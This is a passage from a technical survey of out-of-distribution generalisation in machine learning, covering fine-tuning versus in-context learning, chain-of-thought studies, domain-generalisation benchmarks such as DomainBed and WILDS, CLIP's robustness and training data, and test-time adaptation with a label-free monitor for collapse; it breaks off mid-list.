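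The test measured whether a model gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The two methods can be compared by AUC but not by raw probabilities, which also depend on the prompt and on the model's earlier training.

When the test strings came from the same language as the examples, fine-tuning usually worked better than in-context learning. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the average was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but only 0.59 for Llama 3, and newer or larger models were not always better. A few models, including Mistral-7B, came close to their fine-tuned scores.

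For the OOD test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new languages without further examples. Fine-tuning lost its advantage and did about as well as in-context learning. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

This does not contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because the two OOD tests differ in what a model can infer from its training data. A model that reasons well can work out the reversals and syllogisms from the training documents, but it cannot derive the new grammar rules from strings in the old language. A model that had learned the old language perfectly would treat many strings in the new one as errors. The grammar test is closer to concept shift, where neither method can succeed without new information. In practice, a developer would put strings from the new language in the prompt or fine-tune on them,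 but this experiment did not compare those options.

In both studies, in-context learning was sensitive to unfamiliar vocabulary. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but built the strings from tokens that are rare in pretraining data, in-context learning did worst, while fine-tuning's performance changed much less. Results with ordinary language are also mixed. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, they found that fine-tuning generalised better out of distribution. They give this result less weight because the models may have seen the data in pretraining, and because the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples is unclear.

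### Is chain of thought a mirage?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing out steps helps a model with unfamiliar problems, which neither earlier comparison did. The study trained models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, on two operations on short strings of letters. F1 shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

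On new strings with familiar sequences of operations, the models got both the step and the answer right 100% of the time. They failed on new sequences:

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Correct intermediate step | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 only | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |

On F2 F2, the models applied F2 correctly and then seem to have applied F1. The 0.01% of answers that were correct were a coincidence, because F2 F2 and F2 F1 give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%), such as ANAN. The models scored perfectly on F2 F1 only because the order of these two operations makes no difference. They carried out F1 and then F2, as in training. When the researchers replaced F1 with reversing the string, which makes the order matter, accuracy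 on the swapped sequence was zero.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and is not genuine logical inference. But their training data did not show which pattern was right. In the three sequences used to prepare for the F2 F2 test, F1 always follows when F2 comes first. A model could therefore learn "after F2, apply F1" and make no errors in training. The hospital classifier had the same problem, because its spurious feature was equally reliable in every training hospital.

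The tests of length have a similar limitation, because nothing in the training data indicated that length could vary. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters completely right, and they tended to write four letters whatever the input. Performance on new lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues packed the training text to expose the models to a range of lengths.

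Models that had failed on a new kind of sequence learned it quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. The result also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed, since so few examples would be unlikely to teach an operation from scratch. Failures on unfamiliar strings of letters were harder to fix, and fine-tuning helped mainly with strings similar to the added examples.

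The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter. Its main bound on the test loss is

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

where R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the test contains only sequences that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. But the loss can never exceed B, so the bound is then compatible with any result from complete success to complete failure.

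The main contrary evidence is the Atom-Task experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which models trained on three-step problems solved most nine-step ones. The theorem on composing familiar steps would suggest this result. Model size is unlikely to explain why Zhao and colleagues found otherwise, because they also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both larger than the 4-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues used. After training on two-step problems, these models solved almost no problems with one or three steps. On new sequences of two operations, LLaMA3-8B was right 8.52% of the time and Qwen3-14B 0.01%.

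The variety of the training data is a more likely explanation. With many operations in many orders, a shortcut such as "after F2, apply F1" fails often enough in training that the model stops using it. The theorem also assumes that each step is familiar given everything the model has written so far. In the F2 F2 test, applying F2 was familiar, but applying it after another F2 was not. Nobody has yet tested the effect of variety directly by changing only the number of operations and orders within one of these setups.

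Zhao and colleagues also tested changes to the format of the questions. With random changes to 5% of the input, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B's to about 10%. With changes to 30% of the input, both were near 1% or below. Some of these changes alter the problem itself. For instance, deleting one of the two operation labels turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, which the models had never seen. The figures therefore mix sensitivity to format with failure to handle a new number of steps.

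### Prompt examples from a new domain

The experiments so far use artificial tasks. Saha and Shmakov (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, used real data with a training set they controlled. Their model, iAmTime, works with series of numbers over time, such as hourly electricity use. Its prompt can contain examples, each with an input series and the desired output. For one experiment, they left all climate and healthcare data out of training and then tested forecasts in those two domains, with prompt examples from different sources:

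| Source of the prompt examples | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| New domains | 71.3% | 50.1% |
| Training domains | 69.0% | 50.8% |
| New domains, with random distortions | 66.2% | 46.7% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons with other forecasting models that iAmTime won. The skill score is its average improvement over a simple forecast that repeats the previous season's values. Examples from the new domains gave the best win rate, but those from the training domains gave a slightly better skill score. Distorted examples were worse on both measures.

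The experiment has no version without examples, so it does not show how much they helped. On the 32 single-variable forecasting tasks in a wider benchmark, adding examples raised the skill score only from 37.1% to 37.8%. Examples of an unrelated task, such as classification, lowered it to 20.4%, so a system that chooses its examples badly can do much worse than one that uses none.

Examples mattered far more when they were the only source of essential information. In Saha and Shmakov's classification tests, each class has a numerical code that changes with each prompt, so the model can learn the codes only from the examples. Accuracy was 81.3% with correct examples, 20.6% with no examples and 11.0% when the outputs were swapped among the examples. In forecasting, the model doesn't need examples to identify the task, and the history of the series it must continue provides much of the information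 it needs.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the new domains were. The training collections class solar and wind power as energy, so those series could stay in the training data even though they depend on the weather. Researchers who control the training data can exclude a label such as "climate", but related patterns can remain under other labels.

### Applying the results to frontier models

Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models of very different sizes, but all of those models learned from equally narrow data. Frontier developers increase the variety of their data along with the size of their models, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when both grow. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B did have broad pretraining, but they were then fine-tuned for 24,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or about three million examples of one narrow task, counting repeats.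 Their failures may be a result of this fine-tuning, and they don't show how well a frontier model would do if a user explained F1 and F2 in the prompt.

The comparisons between fine-tuning and in-context learning have a similar gap. Ghosh and colleagues tested models that had at most 13 billion parameters and had not been instruction-tuned. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and say that newer reasoning models need separate study. A model that can write at length before it answers might recover a reversed fact by recalling candidates and checking each one, but their scoring method did not allow this.

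Making the material unfamiliar can also bias the comparison. Nonsense words and rare tokens weaken in-context learning, but most new facts that users care about are written in ordinary words. The experiments may therefore understate the benefit of putting a new fact in the prompt. Studies that compare retrieval with fine-tuning using real events avoid this problem, but they leave researchers less certain about what the model already knew.

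Inventing a new fact is also much easier than inventing a new way of reasoning. Anyone can make up a celebrity and be confident that she appears in no model's training data, but even derivatoids were modelled on derivatives, which pretraining data cover thoroughly. To know whether a frontier model has learned a method of reasoning or was trained on close variants of every test problem, researchers would need to search its pretraining data or train a comparable model without the relevant material. For the largest models, only the developers have the data and computing power to do that.

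## Benchmarks of training objectives and training data

Most of the controlled experiments above use artificial tasks. Benchmarks of domain generalisation use more realistic data, but they control only which domains a model sees in its last round of training. PACS, for example, contains images of seven classes, such as giraffes and houses, in four styles: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeat this for each style, and average the four accuracies.

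Every training method also has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of IRM's penalty. Developers normally pick the settings that work best on *validation data*, which are labelled examples kept out of training. In domain generalisation, developers have no data from the test domain, so it isn't obvious where the validation data should come from.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and validation data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Its benchmark, DomainBed, tries 20 random settings for each method and test domain. Repeating the whole study three times meant training 45,900 networks.

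The settings were chosen in three ways. The first used held-out images from the training domains. The second left out one training domain at a time and measured accuracy on it. The third used images from the test domain itself, which a real developer would not have. The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets for four of the methods, including CORAL, which pushes features to have the same means and covariances in every domain.

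| Method | Validation on training domains | Validation on a left-out training domain | Validation on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

When the validation data came from the training domains, all nine methods scored within 1.7 points of one another. ERM's score varied by about 5 points depending on the choice of validation data, so that choice affected scores more than the training objective did.

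The validation method also changed the ranking of IRM and ERM. IRM scored a point below ERM with validation on the training domains and slightly above it with validation on the test domain. That reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with validation on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% with validation on the test domain. In the original training environments, a classifier that uses colour is more accurate than one that uses shape, so validation on images from those environments favours the colour classifier even if the search has found one that uses shape. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM even with validation on the test domain.

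Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. They also found that their version of ERM beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), and note that other methods might gain from the same improvements.

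### WILDS

Most DomainBed datasets have a few very different domains. WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, has ten datasets from practical applications, and some have thousands of domains. Three of the ten contain text or code. The table shows five of the datasets. The score is accuracy, except for the camera-trap dataset, which uses an F1 score averaged over species.

| Data and what changes | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
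|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Online comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Product reviews, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Python code, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

All three specialised methods did worse than ERM on the reviews and the code, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The hospital scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the ranking of the methods there is uncertain. The specialised methods clearly helped only on the online comments, where the test groups also occur in training, which is the case group DRO was designed for. CORAL and IRM gained on the comments because Koh and colleagues' implementation sampled the minority groups more often, not because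 of their penalties. Even group DRO's 70.0% was 22 points below ERM's average accuracy on all comments.

In WILDS, validation data from extra domains, such as cameras in neither the training set nor the test set, worked at least as well as in-distribution validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. With 323 cameras, results on some unfamiliar cameras are a fair guide to results on others, whereas with only a few domains, accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to accuracy on sketches.

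A lower score on new data can also mean that the new data are harder. In one WILDS dataset, a model learns to find wheat heads in pictures of European fields and is then tested on North American ones, where the plants may grow more densely. To check for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included North American pictures. It scored 63.3% on the North American test, against 49.6% for the first model, so the difference comes from the shift between regions.

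The same kind of check had the opposite result for police stops in New York. A model that predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon was less accurate for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help. Koh and colleagues think the data for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They left this dataset out of WILDS, along with others where a shift had little effect on performance, including sentiment classification across product categories and over time. Because of this selection, WILDS can show how much real shifts can lower performance but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

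### Waterbirds and retraining the last layer

Group DRO's best-known results, described earlier, come from Sagawa and colleagues, who combined it with strong regularisation on two image datasets with rare groups. These were CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

DomainBed, by contrast, tests models on a style that is in none of the training groups. On DomainNet, the largest set of styles in DomainBed, group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%.

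Retraining only the last layer of a trained network, on data where every group is equally common, can improve accuracy on rare groups with less compute. Suppose a network that classifies birds has one feature for the bird's shape, which indicates the right class 85% of the time, and one for the background, which indicates it 95% of the time in the original data. If the two features err independently, the best last layer gives them weights of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.7 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. When the features disagree, the network predicts the class indicated by the background, so it is right on 95% of all images but wrong on every bird with an unusual background. In balanced data the background is uninformative, so retraining reduces its weight to zero, and the classifier is right 85% of the time in every group.

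This needs group labels for the balanced data and works only if the network has kept a feature for shape, as Vuong and colleagues' second necessary condition requires.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) shows how far fixed features can go when the whole style is new. It reports results on PACS with a small pretrained network whose feature layers stay frozen. ERM scored 93.2% when photos were the test style but only 37.6% on the hardest of the other three. The network's pretraining data, ImageNet, consist mostly of photos. (ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes.)

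### Newer comparisons on pretrained models

The same paper then fine-tuned the whole network, with photos as the test style. ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the paper's own causal method 95.0%. The objective made almost no difference because pretraining had already covered photos so well.

Across all four styles, the ranking of the methods has changed little since DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.1% for IRM. Most of the gap between IRM and ERM comes from sketches, where IRM scored 71.1% and ERM 77.1%. SAGM, which looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss, averaged 86.4%.

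Larger pretrained models leave less room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that gives the classifier a description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch", as well as the image. With features from CLIP and from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 image models, the method usually beat ERM on PACS, but the gain was marginal or absent for the largest models. One configuration averaged 98.6%, which is so high that PACS is hardly useful for comparing training methods.

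The case against specialised methods is weaker for models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. They used validation data from the training domains to choose settings. The last column of the table shows results for a model trained on the test domain.

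| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the improvements over ERM as marginal. That fits the sentiment task, the only one with text, where several specialised methods did worse than ERM, but on the motor data the best method gained 8.3 points. Choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates the gain, and the best method on the kitchen data came last on the motor data. But MOOSA had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains. It adds self-supervised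 tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made of features from different inputs. This suggests that the extra tasks help, but not that MOOSA would be the best method on other data.

### Accuracy on the line

Many networks with different designs fall close to a line when their accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. A method can therefore improve OOD accuracy just by making a model better in general, as DomainBed's larger network and data augmentation did.

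The pattern can fail when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses between training and test. In Colored MNIST, for example, relying on colour raises training accuracy but lowers test accuracy.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, researchers measure how far a model lies above the line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define the *effective robustness* of a model f as

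ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. For instance, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos collected in nearly the same way as the original. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 69% and have an effective robustness of 6 points.

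A model can have high effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, without coping well with unfamiliar inputs. The prediction is based on models trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web. If those images included many sketches, CLIP would exceed the predicted accuracy on a test of sketches without having generalised to a new style.

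### What explains CLIP's robustness

Unlike ordinary ImageNet models, CLIP learned from 400 million images, from captions instead of class labels, and with a *contrastive loss*, which rewards matching each image to its own caption. To find out which difference matters, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. They trained one network on these images with captions and another on the same images with class labels.

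Both kinds of network lay close to the ordinary ImageNet line, so captions alone did not make a model robust. These networks were weak, and the captioned ones reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion depends on the pattern also holding at higher accuracy. Another experiment, on 15 million web images, replaced CLIP's training with training on images alone, followed by fine-tuning on class names found in the captions. This nearly matched CLIP's accuracy without a language model.

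Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training data is more diverse. The number of images does not explain its robustness, since earlier work they cite found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without labelling each one by hand.

This leaves open whether diverse data teach a model to handle new styles or simply include the test styles. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on drawings with near-duplicates in LAION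 and 35% on those least similar to anything in it.

They then removed 8.3 million images from a training set of 201 million, so that no test drawing had a closer match in the remaining images than in ImageNet. A new CLIP model trained on those remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ordinary model trained on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, would score about 14%. Removing the test-like images therefore reduced CLIP's effective robustness, its lead over such a model, only from about 36 points to 31.

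But the training set still contained many drawings, and a drawing of a dog can help a model recognise a drawing of a cat. In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photos, *renditions* (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They kept 57 million images that were very likely to be natural, and trained separate CLIP models on this set and on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

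| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on natural photos. The model's effective robustness on renditions dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photos did not make up for the missing renditions.

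The two results are compatible because CLIP's success with sketches owes much to the presence of the style in its training data and little to close matches to the test images. The 17.8% may also include some leakage. The classifier for natural photos was right about 98% of the time on validation images, so about a million of the 57 million training images may not have been natural photos.

### Choosing pretraining data

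These results give developers a reason to add training data of the kind that users will submit. Replacing 13 million photos with renditions raised the model's score on renditions by 23 points and lowered its score on photos by less than one point. Much smaller amounts may be enough. The model trained on the random web images did almost as well, although the classifiers estimated that only 8% to 14% of those images were clearly renditions. Fewer added renditions were also needed when the fixed set of photos was larger, so the photos taught the model something useful for other styles. Zhao and colleagues' language models likewise needed very few fine-tuning examples to learn a new kind of sequence.

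Removing irrelevant data can save computation. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded the images least similar to six common tests. CLIP did about as well when trained on the remaining 100 million images as when trained on a set of 200 million. DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers compete to select training data for CLIP-like models, has also used image similarity to select images that resemble ImageNet. Developers who use the test images to select data bring the training distribution closer to the test. This is sensible when the test represents real use, but it makes the test a weaker measure of performance on unfamiliar inputs.

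Filtering can also remove the variety that a model needs. When Fang and colleagues kept only images whose captions passed a filter for English, they lost a fifth of their training images, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%. Accuracy also fell on all five distribution-shift tests, for example from 10.9% to 8.9% on a test made of artworks and other renditions.

### How fine-tuning can erode robustness

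Pretraining on diverse data helps only if the model keeps what it learned. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. A small linear model shows how this can happen. Let the features of an input x be Bx and the prediction be v·Bx, where v is the last layer, and use half the squared error as the loss. One gradient step on B, with step size η, changes the features of another input x′ by

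−η (v·Bx − y)(x·x′) v

Training on an input x changes the features of similar inputs but not those of inputs orthogonal to x. The last layer v then adjusts to the changed features and may no longer suit the unchanged ones. If v starts with random values, the error v·Bx − y is large, so the features change a lot. Training v first, with B fixed, reduces this problem. If it cuts the error from 2 to 0.1 and leaves v about the same length, the first update to B changes the features only a twentieth as much.

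Another remedy is to average the weights of the models from before and after fine-tuning. For small changes in the weights, the averaged model's outputs are close to the average of the two models' outputs. Suppose that on a sketch, the right class's score minus the best wrong class's score is +2 before fine-tuning and −1 after, while on a photo it is −0.5 before and +3 after. Averaging gives +0.5 on the sketch and +1.25 on the photo, so the averaged model classifies both correctly. It needs no more computation at inference than a single model.

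In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured these effects on five DomainBed datasets. They fine-tuned an open version of CLIP on all but one domain. The first two columns of results split the test images by how well CLIP's image features matched the correct class name before fine-tuning.

| Model | Good match | Poor match | All images |
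|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 72.0% | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| Average of weights from successive training steps | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on every domain, including the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Fine-tuning with ERM lowered CLIP's average accuracy by 6 points. On PACS, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.2%, slightly below that of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ImageNet network. Training the last layer before the others recovered less than a point on average. Averaging the weights from successive training steps gained 8 points over ERM. CLIPood, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, gained almost 13, but it also uses CLIP's text features during training, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

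Vuong and colleagues suggest that averaging several solutions succeeds where invariance objectives often fail because it is more likely to preserve all the information about the features that determine the label. An invariance penalty can remove some of that information. Averaging also needs no domain labels, which the penalties require.

Teterwak and colleagues argue that most methods exploit what pretraining has already taught the model and learn few new general features. The low scores in the "poor match" column support this. But a poor match only means that CLIP found an image hard, and its training data may still have included similar images. Many of these images show an object that is small or appears alongside other objects. The experiment also used each method's recommended settings instead of DomainBed's hyperparameter search, so better tuning might have helped ERM.

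### Shifts that training did not solve

The clearest failures are on Terra Incognita, a DomainBed dataset of camera-trap photos of wildlife in different places. On images that CLIP matched well, the best method in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison scored 63.5%, while the model also trained on the test location scored 93.4%. On poorly matched images, the scores were 24.9% and 83.2%. The photos therefore contain enough information to identify most of the animals, but none of the methods learned to use it from photos taken at other locations.

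The gap is similar for the motors. For one operating condition, the best of Dong and colleagues' methods scored 51.1% without training data from that condition, while a model trained on such data scored 99.8%. All their methods also became much less accurate when one type of input was corrupted or missing, and some became worse at detecting their own errors.

For text, the largest measured gap is on the worst demographic group in the WILDS comments, where group DRO recovered 14 of the 36 points that ERM had lost. The WILDS text models are small by current standards and only perform classification, so these results provide little evidence about large language models that write long answers. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model knows facts newer than its training data.

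When the missing information concerns style or location, labelled examples from the new domain are often the simplest remedy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether a network trained on photos should be expected to recognise cartoons, since anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could collect and label a few cartoons.

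## Benchmarks of test-time adaptation and training on the test task

A camera trap in a new location soon produces thousands of unlabelled photos. The training methods above cannot use them, but test-time adaptation can. Whether a system adapts to one input at a time or to a stream affects what it can learn this way.

A system that adapts to a single input can use only that input and any altered copies it makes. It may be able to detect that a photo is blurred, but not how common each animal is at the site. If it restores its original parameters after each answer, a bad update affects only one answer. A system that adapts to a stream keeps its changes, so it can pool evidence from many photos, but its mistakes also accumulate. It also can't always determine why its outputs have changed. If a model labels 500 photos in a row as deer, a herd may be grazing in front of the camera, or the model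 may have collapsed to giving the same answer for every photo.

Some tasks include labelled examples, such as a puzzle with three solved cases, so a system can train on correct answers and doesn't need a substitute such as entropy.

### Early gains on corrupted images

The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same with smaller images. The early results for TTT and Tent were measured on favourable streams of test images, in which every image had the same corruption and the classes arrived in random order.

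Gains on these benchmarks can be large. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 29.4% without adaptation, 35.2% with Tent, and 45.6% with WATT, a later method that averages the weights of several adapted models. Despite its higher average, Tent reduced accuracy on images with glass blur from 14.2% to 3.7%.

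### Small batches and changing streams

Shamsi and colleagues also compared methods on three harder kinds of stream, all at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. In the first, the system receives one image at a time but keeps its changes from one image to the next. In the second, the class frequencies are extremely skewed and keep changing, so recent images may nearly all show the same class. The third mixes all 15 corruptions.

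Tent's original recipe recomputes the mean of each feature over a batch, which tells the system little when the batch is one image. The comparison therefore used two networks that normalise features within each image, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. It covered three methods that adapt one model:

- Tent minimises entropy on every image.
- SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, skips unreliable images and looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss.
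- DeYO adds another filter. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and learns from the image only if shuffling clearly lowers the probability of the predicted class. A prediction that survives shuffling probably depended on texture or colour and not on the object's shape.

| Network and stream | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one image at a time | 29.9% | 51.6% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
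| Transformer, changing class frequencies | 29.9% | 53.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Transformer, mixed corruptions | 29.9% | 32.4% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| ResNet, changing class frequencies | 30.6% | 21.2% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| ResNet, mixed corruptions | 30.6% | 29.8% | 38.1% | 31.4% |

Adaptation nearly doubled the transformer's accuracy in most of these tests. On the ResNet, it helped much less, and Tent did worse than no adaptation on both streams. DeYO did best when all the images had the same corruption, and SAR did best when the corruptions were mixed.

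The worst failures again occurred on particular corruptions. When class frequencies changed, the ResNet's accuracy on foggy images fell from 33.6% without adaptation to about 1% with either Tent or DeYO. With SAR it was 35.3%, perhaps because SAR restores the original parameters when entropy becomes too low. DeYO would still look like a better choice than SAR based on its average accuracy of 41.7% across the corruptions.

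Every method also has settings, such as the learning rate, that someone must choose without labels from the stream. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, whose monitoring method appears below, ran Tent on images with mild noise at two learning rates. Its predictions stayed varied at a suitable rate, but at a rate of 0.1 it assigned every image to the same class after a few steps. Choosing the rate that gives the lowest entropy would not prevent this, because a model that has collapsed in this way can have very low entropy.

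Shamsi and colleagues chose their method's settings by a grid search, partly based on performance, and then kept them fixed. Measuring performance requires labels. Scores obtained this way show how a method performs when tuned well, but a team with only unlabelled photos can't count on tuning it that well.

### Long runs and periodic resets

A short benchmark may end before a model collapses. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) ran adaptation methods on long streams of ImageNet photos whose corruptions kept changing. All but one of the published methods it tested, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually became less accurate than the unadapted model. A simple baseline, which adapts by minimising entropy and resets to the original parameters at regular intervals, matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

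This fits the two phases that *The Entropy Enigma* (Press et al.) describes, in which accuracy first rises and later falls. Regular resets can keep a model in the first phase, but they also discard useful changes. A model that needs 100 batches to adapt spends a tenth of its time relearning if it resets every 1,000 batches, and half if it resets every 200. If the interval is too long, the model may collapse before the next reset.

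### Detecting harm without labels

A reset does not help when the shift has become too severe even for a freshly adapted model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, present a way to detect this, and collapse too, without labels from the stream. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, measure the original model's error rate on 1,000 labelled examples and compute an upper bound on its true error rate.
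2. After each batch, compute a lower bound on the adapting model's average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The system can therefore check after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

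The second step would normally need labels. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty instead, and call an input uncertain if the probability of the top class is below a threshold. As shares of all inputs,

errors = uncertain − uncertain but right + confident but wrong

Only the first term on the right can be measured without labels. The method assumes that, on average, the share of inputs that are uncertain but right exceeds its value on the labelled examples by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. Under this assumption, the error rate is at least the uncertain share minus the share of labelled examples that were uncertain but right. For example, if 5% of the labelled examples were uncertain but right, and 40% of the inputs since deployment are uncertain, at least 35% of the answers are wrong.

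Tent makes a model more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would gradually stop flagging anything. After each update, the system therefore runs the adapted model on the same 1,000 labelled examples and picks the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. Under the most severe noise in ImageNet-C, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps with all four. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photos or on satellite images from later years, where errors increased but remained within the tolerance. It also detected the collapse caused by the high learning rate, even though a collapsed model can be very confident. This is probably because such a model gets almost every labelled example wrong, so the new threshold flags nearly everything.

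The monitor has several limits:

- Nobody can check its assumption on a deployed stream without labels.
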